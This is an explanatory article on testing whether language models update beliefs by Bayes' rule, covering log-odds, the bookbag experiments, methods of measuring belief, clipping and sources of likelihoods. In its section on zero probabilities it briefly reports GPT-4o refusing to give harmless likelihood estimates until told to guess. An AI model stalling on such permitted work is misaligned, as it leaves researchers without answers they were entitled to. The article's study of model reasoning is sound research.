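# Testing whether a language model's belief updates follow Bayes' rule

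## Bayes' rule in odds form and the test built on it

Bayes' rule is a theorem that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Statisticians, philosophers and psychologists have long used it as a standard for reasoning under uncertainty. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, which compute a probability for each possible next piece of text.

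A language model's "belief" in a claim here means the probability that a tester obtains from the model for that claim, given an input text. The tester obtains this probability, adds a piece of evidence to the text, and obtains it again, without changing the model's trained parameters. Over many cases, the test compares the actual change in probability with the change Bayes' rule requires.

### From the rule to log-odds

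A hypothesis, H, is a claim that may be true or false. Evidence, E, is whatever the reasoner then learns. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability after it; the bar reads "given". The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that this evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. It is easy to mix up with the posterior. If it has rained, the street is almost certainly wet, but a wet street may have some other cause. Bayes' rule connects the terms:

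P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The difficult term in Bayes' rule is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Computing it requires listing every hypothesis that could have produced the evidence, multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and adding up the results. This is easy for a coin that is either fair or loaded in a known way, but nobody can list every hypothesis that could have produced a sentence of ordinary English.

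The way round this is to write the rule out for two hypotheses and divide one equation by the other. P(E) stands in both and cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The odds between two hypotheses are the ratio of their probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios because the two hypotheses need not cover every possibility. One of its examples compares William Shakespeare with Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author, which can be done without considering the thousands of other authors the speaker might prefer. However, the odds between Shakespeare and Austen don't show whether either is at all probable.

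Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and moving the prior to the left gives the identity on which the test rests:

ln[P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)] − ln[P(H₁) / P(H₂)] = ln[P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the observed update, which is the log-odds after the evidence minus the log-odds before it. The right side is the expected update, also known as the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the evidence favours H₁, negative when it favours H₂, and zero when it favours neither. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the two sides are equal whatever the prior was. When evidence arrives in rounds, they are equal for each round separately, provided that the likelihoods are conditional on everything the reasoner had already learned.

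### One step worked through

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play simple games against an opponent with hidden properties. One of their prompts describes an opponent who plays A or B in each round and belongs to one of two types. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28, and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. The prompt lists the moves so far but not the opponent's type.

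Suppose the opponent now plays A. The expected update for type 1 against type 2 is ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81. A reasoner who thought the types equally likely started at log-odds of 0 and should finish at −0.81. That is odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31), for type 1.

Suppose the model's probability for type 1 falls from 0.50 before the move to 0.40 after it. Its log-odds then fall from 0 to ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, which is in the right direction but only half the change Bayes' rule requires.

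If the opponent had played B, the expected update would have been ln(0.72/0.37) = +0.67. The updates from an A followed by a B nearly cancel, so a reasoner who started with a probability of 0.50 for type 1 would end at 0.46.

The example assumes an even prior, although the prompt contains no information about how common the two types are. The test does not need that information, because a single A lowers the log-odds of type 1 by 0.81 whatever the prior. A reasoner who starts at 0.90 for type 1 has prior odds of 9 to 1, which a single A cuts to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. That is a fall of 10 percentage points, compared with 19 for a reasoner who starts at 0.50. A tester who compared raw probabilities would therefore need a new target for every starting point.

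### Why anyone should update this way

Bayes' rule, as mathematics, relates only probabilities that a reasoner holds at one time. Conditionalization is a further requirement that Bayes' rule does not imply. It requires that after learning E, the reasoner's new probability for H equal the old probability for H given E. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, state this as a rule for a rational agent and note that someone who recommends it needs to justify it.

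One justification is the Dutch book argument over time, a "Dutch book" being a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis gave the argument in a 1972 course handout, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Lewis's own text, *Why conditionalize?*, appeared much later and is now online as Lewis (2010). In the opponent example, suppose someone holds 0.50 on each type and plans to move only to 0.40 on type 1 after seeing an A. Today they consider 31 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the opponent is type 1 and is called off if the opponent plays B. A bookmaker who knows the plan buys this bet from them for 31 cents and, if an A comes up, sells it back for 40, so they lose nine cents whichever type the opponent is. To make them lose after a B too, the bookmaker also sells them a side bet that pays nine cents on an A and costs four,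 which they also consider fair. They now lose about four cents in every case.

Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a similar set of three wagers that guarantees a loss of two cents. The bookmaker is a dramatic device, and *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) makes its argument without one. It argues that a person who violates the rule may face one decision before the evidence and another after it, and make choices that are certain to turn out worse, by that person's own standards, than other available choices.

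Greaves and Wallace offer a different justification, based on accuracy rather than money. They score each belief by its closeness to the truth and judge each plan for responding to evidence by its expected score, calculated before the evidence arrives. Under conditions that they defend independently, conditionalization is the only plan with the best expected score. With squared error as the score, a reasoner who starts at even odds and moves to 0.31 after an A has an expected error of 0.213, against 0.222 for one who stops at 0.40.

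Neither argument is conclusive. The paper *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that the same betting strategy also supports the Reflection Principle, which says, roughly, that people's current beliefs should defer to the ones they expect to hold later. That principle has convincing counterexamples, such as someone who knows that a drug will make them feel invincible tonight but has no reason to feel invincible now. Since arguments of this form can mislead, the philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test for deciding which ones to trust. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects her test because its standard for coherence is too high. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires conditionalization at all.

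A more practical difficulty is that conditionalization applies to evidence of which the reasoner has become certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for the other cases. If the reasoner ends up with probability q that the evidence is true, then

new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

Suppose a player half-saw the opponent's move and is 80% sure that it was an A. The probability of type 1 is 0.31 given an A and 0.66 given a B, so a player who started at 0.5 should drop to 0.38. A player who is 74% sure should drop to 0.40, the figure that counted above as half an update. A tester cannot tell from one such number whether a model under-reacted to a move it took as given or reacted correctly to a move it treated as doubtful. Where the prompt states the move as plain fact, the tester can reasonably assume that the model took it as given and under-reacted. That assumption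 is much weaker where the evidence is a rumour or a stranger's remark, and the tester should then include the source by treating the evidence as the fact that somebody said it.

### Weight of evidence

Statisticians used the log-likelihood ratio before anyone applied it to language models. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, called it the weight of evidence. His survey *Weight of Evidence* states the identity as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had published the odds formula in 1921. Turing derived it independently in 1941, and replied "I suppose so" when Good remarked that it was essentially Bayes' theorem.

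The codebreakers used base-10 logarithms and named the unit a ban, after the town of Banbury, which supplied their stationery. A deciban is a tenth of a ban. One deciban of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The opponent's A is about three and a half decibans of evidence against type 1.

Good also argued that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the right measure of the weight of evidence. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and together with the prior it should determine the posterior. These two requirements make the weight a function of the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm is the natural choice if separate pieces of evidence are also to add up. He was scornful of the obvious alternative, the difference between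 posterior and prior. On that measure, a step from 1/2 to 3/4 is as large as a step from 3/4 to certainty, or from 0.9 to 1.15, which is impossible for a probability.

Turing found that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1, so a set of likelihoods that gives any other average contains a mistake. In Good's example, a loaded die shows a six a third of the time, so a six doubles the odds that the die is loaded and any other face multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average ratio is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. In the opponent example, if the opponent is type 2, the average ratio in favour of type 1 is 0.63 × (0.28/0.63) + 0.37 × (0.72/0.37) = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1.

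### Bookbags and poker chips

In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan began to test whether people's belief updates follow the formula. Their standard task used bags of poker chips. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early version with ten bags of 100 chips, some mostly red and some mostly blue. Five students knew how many bags were of each kind and the exact mix, either 70–30 or 60–40. The experimenter chose a bag, drew 20 chips one at a time with replacement, and asked after every draw how probable it was that the bag was mostly red.

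The task is convenient because the likelihoods are known. With 70–30 bags, each red chip adds ln(70/30) = 0.85 to the log-odds of a mostly red bag and each blue chip subtracts the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A person who starts at even odds and sees four more reds than blues should reach odds of about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The experimenters converted each stated probability into log-odds, subtracted the prior log-odds, and plotted the result against the Bayesian value. This is the comparison of observed with expected updates, except that it measures the total update from the original prior to the latest chip instead of the update after each draw.

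People updated in the right direction but not nearly far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. Where Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, they typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. This conservatism might have been a side effect of the probability scale, which leaves less and less room near its ends, so a further experiment with 15 students varied how they answered. One group divided 100 washers between two pegs, another stated odds aloud, and the third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. Both ways of giving odds reduced conservatism somewhat, but all 15 students still had slopes below the Bayesian value, and the best reached about three quarters of it. One student who gave odds aloud updated very consistently, with a correlation of 0.945 between the evidence and the inferred update, but the updates were only about a third as large as they should have been.

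The published article, Phillips and Edwards's *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), followed a year later. It reported three experiments in which participants again usually updated less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. The shortfall did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but it shrank when each chip carried less information. The 1965 report even describes people overreacting to data that carried almost no information.

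It was harder to say why people fell short. They may not have believed what they were told about the bags, as the three answer groups behaved as if a 70–30 bag held roughly 55–45, 56–44 and 57–43. Or they may have understood each chip well enough but combined the chips badly, which is the explanation Edwards came to favour. Edwards mentions an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale in which people supplied their own likelihoods and were still conservative, which is evidence against disbelief being the full explanation.

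In the 60–40 condition, seven of the ten students who gave odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen, not their belief about the bag. A language model asked for a probability may likewise give a number that doesn't express a belief.

### The test for language models

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the bookbag task. It gives language models evidence turn by turn and, where a Bayesian answer can be computed, measures the distance between that answer and the model's current belief. Imran and colleagues measured the updates more directly. They computed observed and expected updates for thousands of combinations of hypothesis pair and evidence, and used the correlation between the two as their score, which they called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC).

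Imran and colleagues also changed where the likelihoods come from. The known mix of chips in a bookbag fixes the likelihoods, but nothing comparable fixes the probability that a reader of Jane Austen will say they like social observers, so they took that probability from the tested model itself. This applies Dale's design to a machine. The test measures coherence, which is how well a model's probabilities agree with one another, so a model with false ideas about novelists can still score well. The opponent example is closer to the bookbag task because the prompt states the likelihoods, and a model that disregards them scores lower. The source of the likelihoods is called the likelihood model, and scores based on different likelihood models may not measure the same thing.

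A tester who wants to run the comparison has to do the following:

1. Choose the hypotheses and the evidence, and form the hypothesis pairs whose odds the test will follow.
2. Obtain the model's probability for each hypothesis before the evidence, then again with the evidence added and the rest of the text unchanged. The difference in log-odds is the observed update.
3. Obtain the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis from a likelihood model. The logarithm of their ratio is the expected update.
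4. Repeat this over many cases and score the match, looking at the size of the updates as well as their correlation. If the evidence comes in rounds, score each round separately too.
5. Set the result beside published scores that used a comparable likelihood model, and check whether something other than Bayesian updating could have produced it.

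## Measuring a model's belief before and after the evidence

Testers measure a model's belief before and after the evidence using the probabilities it assigns to words, its answers to questions, how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly, or the network's internal activations. Every method has biases, and these distort the measured update if they change when the evidence arrives. A bias that adds the same amount to the log-odds both times cancels out when the tester subtracts one measurement from the other.

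### Token probabilities

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To read a belief from the model's token probabilities, the tester writes a lead-in that the name of any hypothesis could complete. Imran and colleagues used "My favourite author is", followed by names such as "William Shakespeare." and "Jane Austen." They added up the log-probabilities of each name's tokens, each conditioned on all the text before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue with exactly that name. To measure the posterior, they put the evidence, such as "I prefer reading social observers", before the lead-in and changed nothing else.

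This method takes little compute because each reading is one short pass through the model and has no sampling error. A category with five authors, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations needs 15 prior readings and 300 posterior ones. But the tester needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to text it did not generate.

The names should all have the same number of tokens. Each extra token multiplies a name's probability by another number below one, so a long name tends to score lower than a short one, however plausible the author. Imran and colleagues therefore specified names of equal length, with at most three tokens including the full stop. Part of the length penalty would cancel in the update, because a name's length is the same before and after the evidence. But each extra token is another place where the evidence can change the model's phrasing without changing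 its belief. Model families split text into tokens differently, so a tester has to check the counts for every model.

Different wordings of the same hypothesis cause a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.06 to continuations that name Shakespeare, half to "William Shakespeare" and half to "Shakespeare" alone. Formally worded evidence might raise the full name's share to three quarters and leave the total at 0.06. The probability of "William Shakespeare" then rises from 0.03 to 0.045, an observed update of ln(0.045/0.03) = 0.41, although Shakespeare is no more probable overall. Summing the probabilities of the main wordings reduces the error, and so does choosing hypotheses that have only one usual name.

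Imran and colleagues measured each prior and each posterior with a separate instance of the model. If the prior answer stayed in the text, the posterior would depend on that answer as well as on the evidence, and the expected update would not account for the answer's effect. They also kept the temperature at 1. Temperature spreads out or sharpens the model's probabilities, and raising it from 1 to 2 would halve the log-odds between any two single tokens.

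A token probability is the probability of a piece of text. It works well for a question about a speaker's favourite author, because the speaker would name the author in words. It works less well for the claim "the opponent is type 1", because the probability of that sentence also depends on how people write about opponents. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt that token probabilities accurately represent the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

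### Asking the model

Researchers can measure a model's verbal belief by asking it about the hypotheses. The simplest way is to ask for a number, which works with any model that can follow an instruction. To get a model's estimate of how often its opponent played A or B, Sobotka and colleagues asked for both probabilities in a fixed data format. The models sometimes wrote fractions such as 4/6, so the program that read the answers had to recognise them. Stated numbers are also coarse, because both models and people tend to give round figures.

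The probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers give a finer measure of its belief. In a poker game with a 20-card deck, Sobotka and colleagues asked which card the opponent held, took the probabilities of the answers 1 to 20, and scaled them to add up to one. Scaling doesn't change the odds between any two cards, but it can hide a failure to answer the question. If the 20 numbers had a total probability of only 0.02, the model would almost certainly have written something else, and the measure would be based on only that 2% of the probability.

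Multiple-choice questions add a bias towards particular letters. When Sobotka and colleagues had models choose a move, the models often gave the better move a probability above 0.9 if it was labelled A, and a much lower one if it was labelled B. Permuting the labels showed that the models favoured the letter A, not the option listed first. The models were choosing actions, but they would also answer a multiple-choice question about beliefs with a letter.

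Samanta and colleagues dealt with this in BayesBench by asking each question several times and moving the options round one place each time. With four options they asked four times, so every hypothesis appeared once under every letter. Suppose a model's true odds for type 1 against type 2 are 1.5, but the letter A triples the odds of the option it labels. The measured odds are then 4.5 with type 1 under A and 0.5 with type 1 under B. The average of their logarithms is (1.50 − 0.69)/2 = 0.405, which is exactly ln 1.5. Averaging the raw probabilities, 0.82 and 0.33, would give 0.58 instead of the correct 0.60.

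Rotation is worthwhile because a model's preference for the letter A may change between the two readings. A constant preference would cancel in the update even if each hypothesis kept its letter. But in the game against an opponent of unknown type, the moves are also called A and B, and a new A in the text might make the answer "A" more probable whatever it stands for. Rotation removes such a shift from each reading separately. It does not remove every effect of order, since an option that comes directly after another still does so in all rotations but one.

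How the question is asked also matters. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere, either one location at a time or all in a single reply. The two procedures produced different predictions from the same data. Values given in a single reply agreed better with one another, because each depended on those already written, but they fitted the observed points less well. A tester who asks for the probabilities of all hypotheses in one reply may similarly get figures that look more consistent with one another but reflect the evidence less faithfully.

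Lei and Cooper also added a warning that the data did not identify a unique curve. When they asked about one location at a time, this warning made the answers more spread out, while an unrelated warning had little effect. A belief test should therefore use exactly the same question before and after the evidence, and the evidence should not include remarks about how conclusive it is.

### Counting repeated answers

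If the interface returns only text, the tester can ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that name each hypothesis. For single-token answers at a temperature of 1, this share approaches the token probability as the number of answers grows. With n answers and a true share of p, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of its log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

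Lei and Cooper drew 50 answers in one of their experiments. At a share of 0.5, this gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, or 0.28 in log-odds. If a perfectly Bayesian model moves from 0.50 to 0.31 after the opponent plays A, its update is −0.81 in log-odds. Both readings contain errors, so the standard error of the update is about 0.42. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 870 answers per reading. Over many cases, the errors average out of the update slope but still lower the correlation, so even a perfect model's correlation would be below 1.

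Small probabilities are harder to estimate from sampled answers. If a hypothesis has a true share of 0.02, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 answers names it, and its estimated log-odds are then minus infinity. Adding half an answer to each count keeps the estimate finite but pulls it towards even odds.

Counting also fails when the model reasons before it answers. If a model correctly works out a 0.69 probability that the opponent is type 2 and is then asked for the opponent's type, it will probably say type 2 every time. Counting its answers would then measure its belief as 100% instead of 69%. It is better to ask such a model for the probability directly and average its answers over several runs.

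### Decoding hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small separate program that computes a score for each hypothesis by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Sobotka and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and left the model itself unchanged. For the repeated games they collected 4,000 games with known answers. They used 65% of these to fit the weights, 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining 20% for testing. In symbols, if h is the hidden state and hypothesis i has weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, the log-odds are

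ln(P₁/P₂) = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂)

When the same probe is used before and after the evidence, the constants cancel, and the observed update is (w₁ − w₂)·(h after − h before). Probing measures the model's internal belief without asking a question that might disturb the model, but it requires open weights, many labelled examples and a new probe for each set of hypotheses.

The main danger is that training pushes a probe towards the Bayesian posterior whether or not the model has computed it. Sobotka and colleagues fitted their probes to the true answers by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Suppose 100 training games lead to the same hidden state and the opponent is type 1 in 31 of them. The probe then minimises its average penalty for that state by giving type 1 a probability of 0.31, which is the Bayesian posterior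 given the hidden state.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every game used the two types from the opponent example, equally often. The correct log-odds would then be −0.81 for every A so far plus 0.67 for every B. A linear probe would learn these weights even from a hidden state that stored only the two counts, and its output would make the model appear to update perfectly by Bayes' rule when it had only counted.

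Sobotka and colleagues checked for something like this by training a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, instead of on hidden states, as a control. It performed nearly as well as the probe only when estimating the opponent's strategy, which is little more than the frequency of past moves. For the opponent's type, it stayed near chance. This is expected if the types' probabilities vary between games, because calculating the correct log-odds then requires multiplying each count by a logarithm of the stated probabilities, and a linear predictor cannot multiply its inputs together.

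The control is good evidence that the model does some of the computation, because the type is easier to find from the hidden states than from the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has computed the Bayesian posterior. The hidden state might contain many partly useful combinations of counts and probabilities, which the probe's training then weights correctly. The control also doesn't show whether the model's own updates are the right size. If some internal quantity moved only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, the probe's training could double the weight on it. An update slope near 1 from a probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule than the same slope from a verbal belief.

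Probe training may also partly explain why internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal beliefs in four of five comparisons. The probes had learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled games, while the model gave its verbal answers without learning from any. The exception was a word-guessing task in which Sobotka and colleagues used no trained probe and instead compared hidden states with the model's own representations of the words. They attributed the poor result to this substitute, which is consistent with probe training producing much of the advantage in the other four comparisons.

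### Answers of 0 and 100%

Log-odds are infinite at a probability of 0 or 1 and change rapidly near those values. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A single infinite value makes a correlation or a mean squared error impossible to compute. Softmax probabilities are almost never exactly 0 or 1, so this problem mostly affects probabilities that the model states as numbers or that are estimated from counts.

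In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on people by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, this time with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025. The model was told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It gave the probability that the man was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used each session's prior and likelihoods to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule required. They collected 420 sessions from each model and compared them with the answers of 294 people.

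Claude estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery in every session, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of sessions, compared with only 34.7% of people. An estimate of 0% puts a zero in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which makes the ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 100%. But Claude reported a posterior of 100% in 63.1% of sessions, and GPT-4o in 6.2%.

For a man who had performed surgery, GPT-4o's median answer rose from 73% to 95%, where Bayes' rule required 100%. Vitali and Banaji consider such differences in probability minute in practice, but in log-odds the observed update was 1.95 and the expected update was infinite. Only three of the 840 likelihood ratios were finite, which left almost no data to correlate. It is also unclear whether the 0% answers expressed certainty, because someone who thinks that one nurse in 300 performs surgery might well answer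 0%.

The experiment also illustrates why each reading needs its own context. Vitali and Banaji ran each session as a single conversation, as in the original experiment, and asked for the likelihoods first in half the sessions. Claude's median prior was 50% when they asked for the prior first and 71% when they asked for the likelihoods first. That is a difference of 0.90 in log-odds before any evidence, more than the whole expected update from one of the opponent's moves. Claude's posteriors were all exactly 100% when the likelihoods came first and had a median of 95% otherwise. People's answers also depended on the order, but less strongly. When asked for likelihoods at the start of a conversation, GPT-4o refused until Vitali and Banaji told it to give its best guess.

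A second experiment replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and the surgery with a call to air traffic control. Across 840 sessions per model, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. After some unrelated questions, the models rated a fictional Person X, who judged a man more likely than a woman to be a doctor despite knowing that both had performed surgery. On seven-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. In a pilot study with imaginary money, Claude gave 15 cents to someone who judged the man and woman equally likely to be a doctor, and nothing to Person X. GPT-4o gave each about 15 cents.

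Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for using base rates after doing the same themselves. Their data suggest that the condemnation was partly justified. If no nurse performs surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. The zeros from the hospital experiment therefore support a low rating for accuracy, but they do not explain why Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time.

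### Clipping

A tester can avoid infinite values by clipping, which means choosing a floor, such as 0.01, and replacing every probability below it with 0.01 and every probability above 0.99 with 0.99. The choice of floor then determines the size of the update:

| Answers | Update with a floor of 0.01 | Update with a floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief moves from 50% to 100% | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Belief moves from 99.5% to 99.9% | 0 | 1.6 |
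| Evidence has probability 34% under one hypothesis and 0% under the other | 3.5 | 5.8 |

The 34% in the last row is GPT-4o's median estimate for male doctors. Its observed update of 1.95 is a little over half of the expected update with the higher floor and a third of it with the lower one. This difference comes entirely from the tester's choice of floor. The middle row shows a different error, in which clipping makes a model that responded to the evidence appear to have ignored it.

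The tester should fix the floor before seeing the results, report how many readings it changed, and repeat the analysis with another floor. Asking the model for decimals or odds helps distinguish a small probability from one rounded to zero. If most readings still need clipping, as they would have in the hospital experiment, the score mainly reflects the floor, and the tester should use evidence that is less conclusive.

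### Which method to use

For an open-weight model trained only to continue text, token probabilities are the best choice, with names of equal length and a fresh context for each reading. For a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice question with rotated options is better if the tester can see the answer probabilities. Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. An option missing from that list has a small but unknown probability, which the tester should treat like a clipped value, not as zero.

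If only the model's text is available, the tester should ask for a probability to one decimal place, start a new conversation each time, and average several answers for each reading. The tester should do the same for models that reason before they answer. Counting how often the model names each hypothesis is a last resort for models that don't give usable numbers.

A probe is a useful supplement to a verbal or token-probability reading when the model's weights are open and the true answers are known. The tester should also train the raw-information control and run the full update test on both the control and the probe. If the control scores about as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model updates by Bayes' rule.

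## Finding the likelihood ratio the update should match

The expected update depends on where the tester gets the likelihoods. In the opponent example, the model's log-odds for type 1 fell by 0.41 after an A, half the fall of 0.81 that the probabilities in the prompt require. But suppose the same model, when asked, gives type 1 a 40% chance of playing A and type 2 a 60% chance. The expected update is then ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, which matches the model's actual update, so its beliefs are coherent and its only mistake was to misjudge how the two types play.

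Edwards faced this ambiguity when people behaved as if a 70–30 bag held something closer to 55–45. Someone testing a language model can take the likelihoods from a random process described in the prompt, the probabilities the tested model assigns to text, the model whose behaviour is the evidence, or numbers in the tested model's output. The meaning of a mismatch between the update and the likelihood ratio depends on which source is used.

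### A process described in the prompt

If the prompt describes a coin, an urn or an opponent with a fixed strategy, the tester can calculate the likelihoods exactly. The test then measures whether the model correctly uses likelihoods given in the prompt. With the opponent above, every A should change the log odds by −0.81, because each type's moves do not depend on earlier rounds.

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote a harder prompt in which the opponent's strategy depends on whether the round is blue or red. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.5 in blue rounds and 0.82 in red rounds, while type 2 plays A with probability 0.8 in blue rounds and 0.05 in red rounds. An A in a blue round is therefore weak evidence for type 2, with an expected update of ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. An A in a red round is strong evidence for type 1, with an expected update of ln(0.82/0.05) = +2.80. A model that confuses the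 colours will often update in the wrong direction.

In another version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model must work out the strategies by finding the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the published example, type 1 should play A about 51% of the time and type 2 70% of the time, so the expected update after an A is about −0.33. A model that gets this wrong may have failed to solve the game rather than updated badly, so a tester interested in updating should state the probabilities directly.

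The prompt also has to rule out other reasonable interpretations. When Sobotka and colleagues asked models to estimate an opponent's strategy, they warned that players may adapt during the game. They left this warning out of the prompt with the two types. If they had included it, a model could reasonably have given less weight to early moves, and −0.81 would no longer have been the only defensible update.

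### The tested model's own text probabilities

Imran and colleagues took their likelihoods from the tested model itself. Each of their prompts opens with a short conversation history. In the novelist example it is "We've been discussing literary styles and historical contexts in literature." The rest of the prompt depends on the quantity they wanted:

| Quantity | Text after the opening | Words scored |
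|---|---|---|
| Prior | My favourite author is | William Shakespeare. |
| Likelihood | My favourite author is William Shakespeare. I prefer reading | social observers. |
| Posterior | I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is | William Shakespeare. |

They then replaced Shakespeare with Jane Austen and scored all three prompts again. The score counts only the words in the right-hand column, and the other words provide context. Imran and colleagues measured the likelihoods in separate conversations too.

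Suppose the model gives Shakespeare a prior of 0.04 and Austen 0.02, and gives "social observers." a probability of 0.00002 after Shakespeare and 0.00006 after Austen. The evidence is three times as probable under Austen, so her odds against Shakespeare should rise from 1:2 to 3:2, an expected update of ln 3 = 1.10. If the model instead gives both authors a posterior of 0.03, her odds have risen only to 1:1, an observed update of ln 2 = 0.69.

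This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, because every number comes from the same model and the same kind of measurement. An author's prior times the likelihood is the probability of the text with the author first and the evidence second. The probability of the evidence times the author's posterior is the probability of the text in the opposite order. The probability of the evidence is the same for both authors, so it cancels in the ratio between them. The observed and expected updates are therefore equal exactly when the odds between Shakespeare and Austen are the same in both orders. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this, because the model predicts text from left to right and the two orders are different texts.

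Unlike the novelists' names, the evidence texts do not need equal lengths, because the same text appears on both sides of the ratio. In the novelist example, they range from "subtle irony" to a nearly 40-word description of enduring classics. But each token in a long text changes the ratio slightly, and some of these changes come from phrasing, which adds noise to the expected update.

The scheme also leaves the words "I prefer reading" out of the likelihood, although the posterior prompt contains them and the prior prompt does not. If Austen's admirers are more likely than Shakespeare's to bring up their reading, those words are evidence too. A tester can score the whole sentence to check whether including them changes the ratio much.

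### The behaviour of another model

When language models play against each other, nobody states how probable each move is. Sobotka and colleagues obtained these probabilities by counterfactual assignment, which means telling the acting model that it holds a card it may not really hold. In their poker game, with a deck numbered 1 to 20, the method works as follows:

1. Take the public history of the game up to the opponent's move.
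2. Give this history to the model that plays the opponent, and tell it that its private card is a 1. Repeat this for every other possible card.
3. For each card, record the probability that the model gives to the move it actually made.
4. For any two cards, divide one probability by the other and take the logarithm. This is the expected update for a player who saw the move.

Suppose the opponent bet 15 chips, and the acting model gives this bet a probability of 0.30 when it holds an 18 and 0.10 when it holds a 4. The bet should then raise an observer's log-odds of an 18 versus a 4 by ln(0.30/0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

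Sobotka and colleagues used the same method for The Chameleon, a word game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The players take turns giving one-word clues. For each possible chameleon, the tester gives the speaking model that assignment and records the probability of the clue it actually gave.

The tester's prompt should give the speaker only the information that player would have in the game. A speaker who is the chameleon must not see the secret word, and any other speaker should know the word but not who the chameleon is. For an observer who also knows the word, a clue from player 1 should therefore leave the odds between players 2 and 3 unchanged. If the prompt names player 2 as the chameleon, player 1 has information it lacked in the game, and that alone may change the probabilities of its clues.

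Sobotka and colleagues describe their score as a measure of self-consistency, but they also call the expected updates "ground-truth". Both descriptions are reasonable when the prompt states the opponent's strategies, because the model then has the true likelihoods. In poker, the observing model may lack accurate information about how the acting model behaves. Suppose the observer treats a bet as three times as likely with an 18 as with a 4, and so raises its log-odds of an 18 over a 4 by ln 3, or 1.10, after a bet. If the acting model bluffs so much that it bets equally often with both cards, the expected update is zero. The test then counts the observer's whole update as an error, even though the update follows coherently from its false belief about its opponent.

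The observing model can mispredict its opponent even if both players are copies of the same model, because predicting another player's move is a different task from choosing one. The poker test therefore measures both how coherent the observer's updates are and how accurately it predicts its opponent. To separate the two, the tester can also ask the observer how likely the opponent would be to make that move with each card. If the observer's updates match these predictions but not the acting model's probabilities, it has misjudged its opponent. If they don't match its own predictions either, its beliefs are incoherent.

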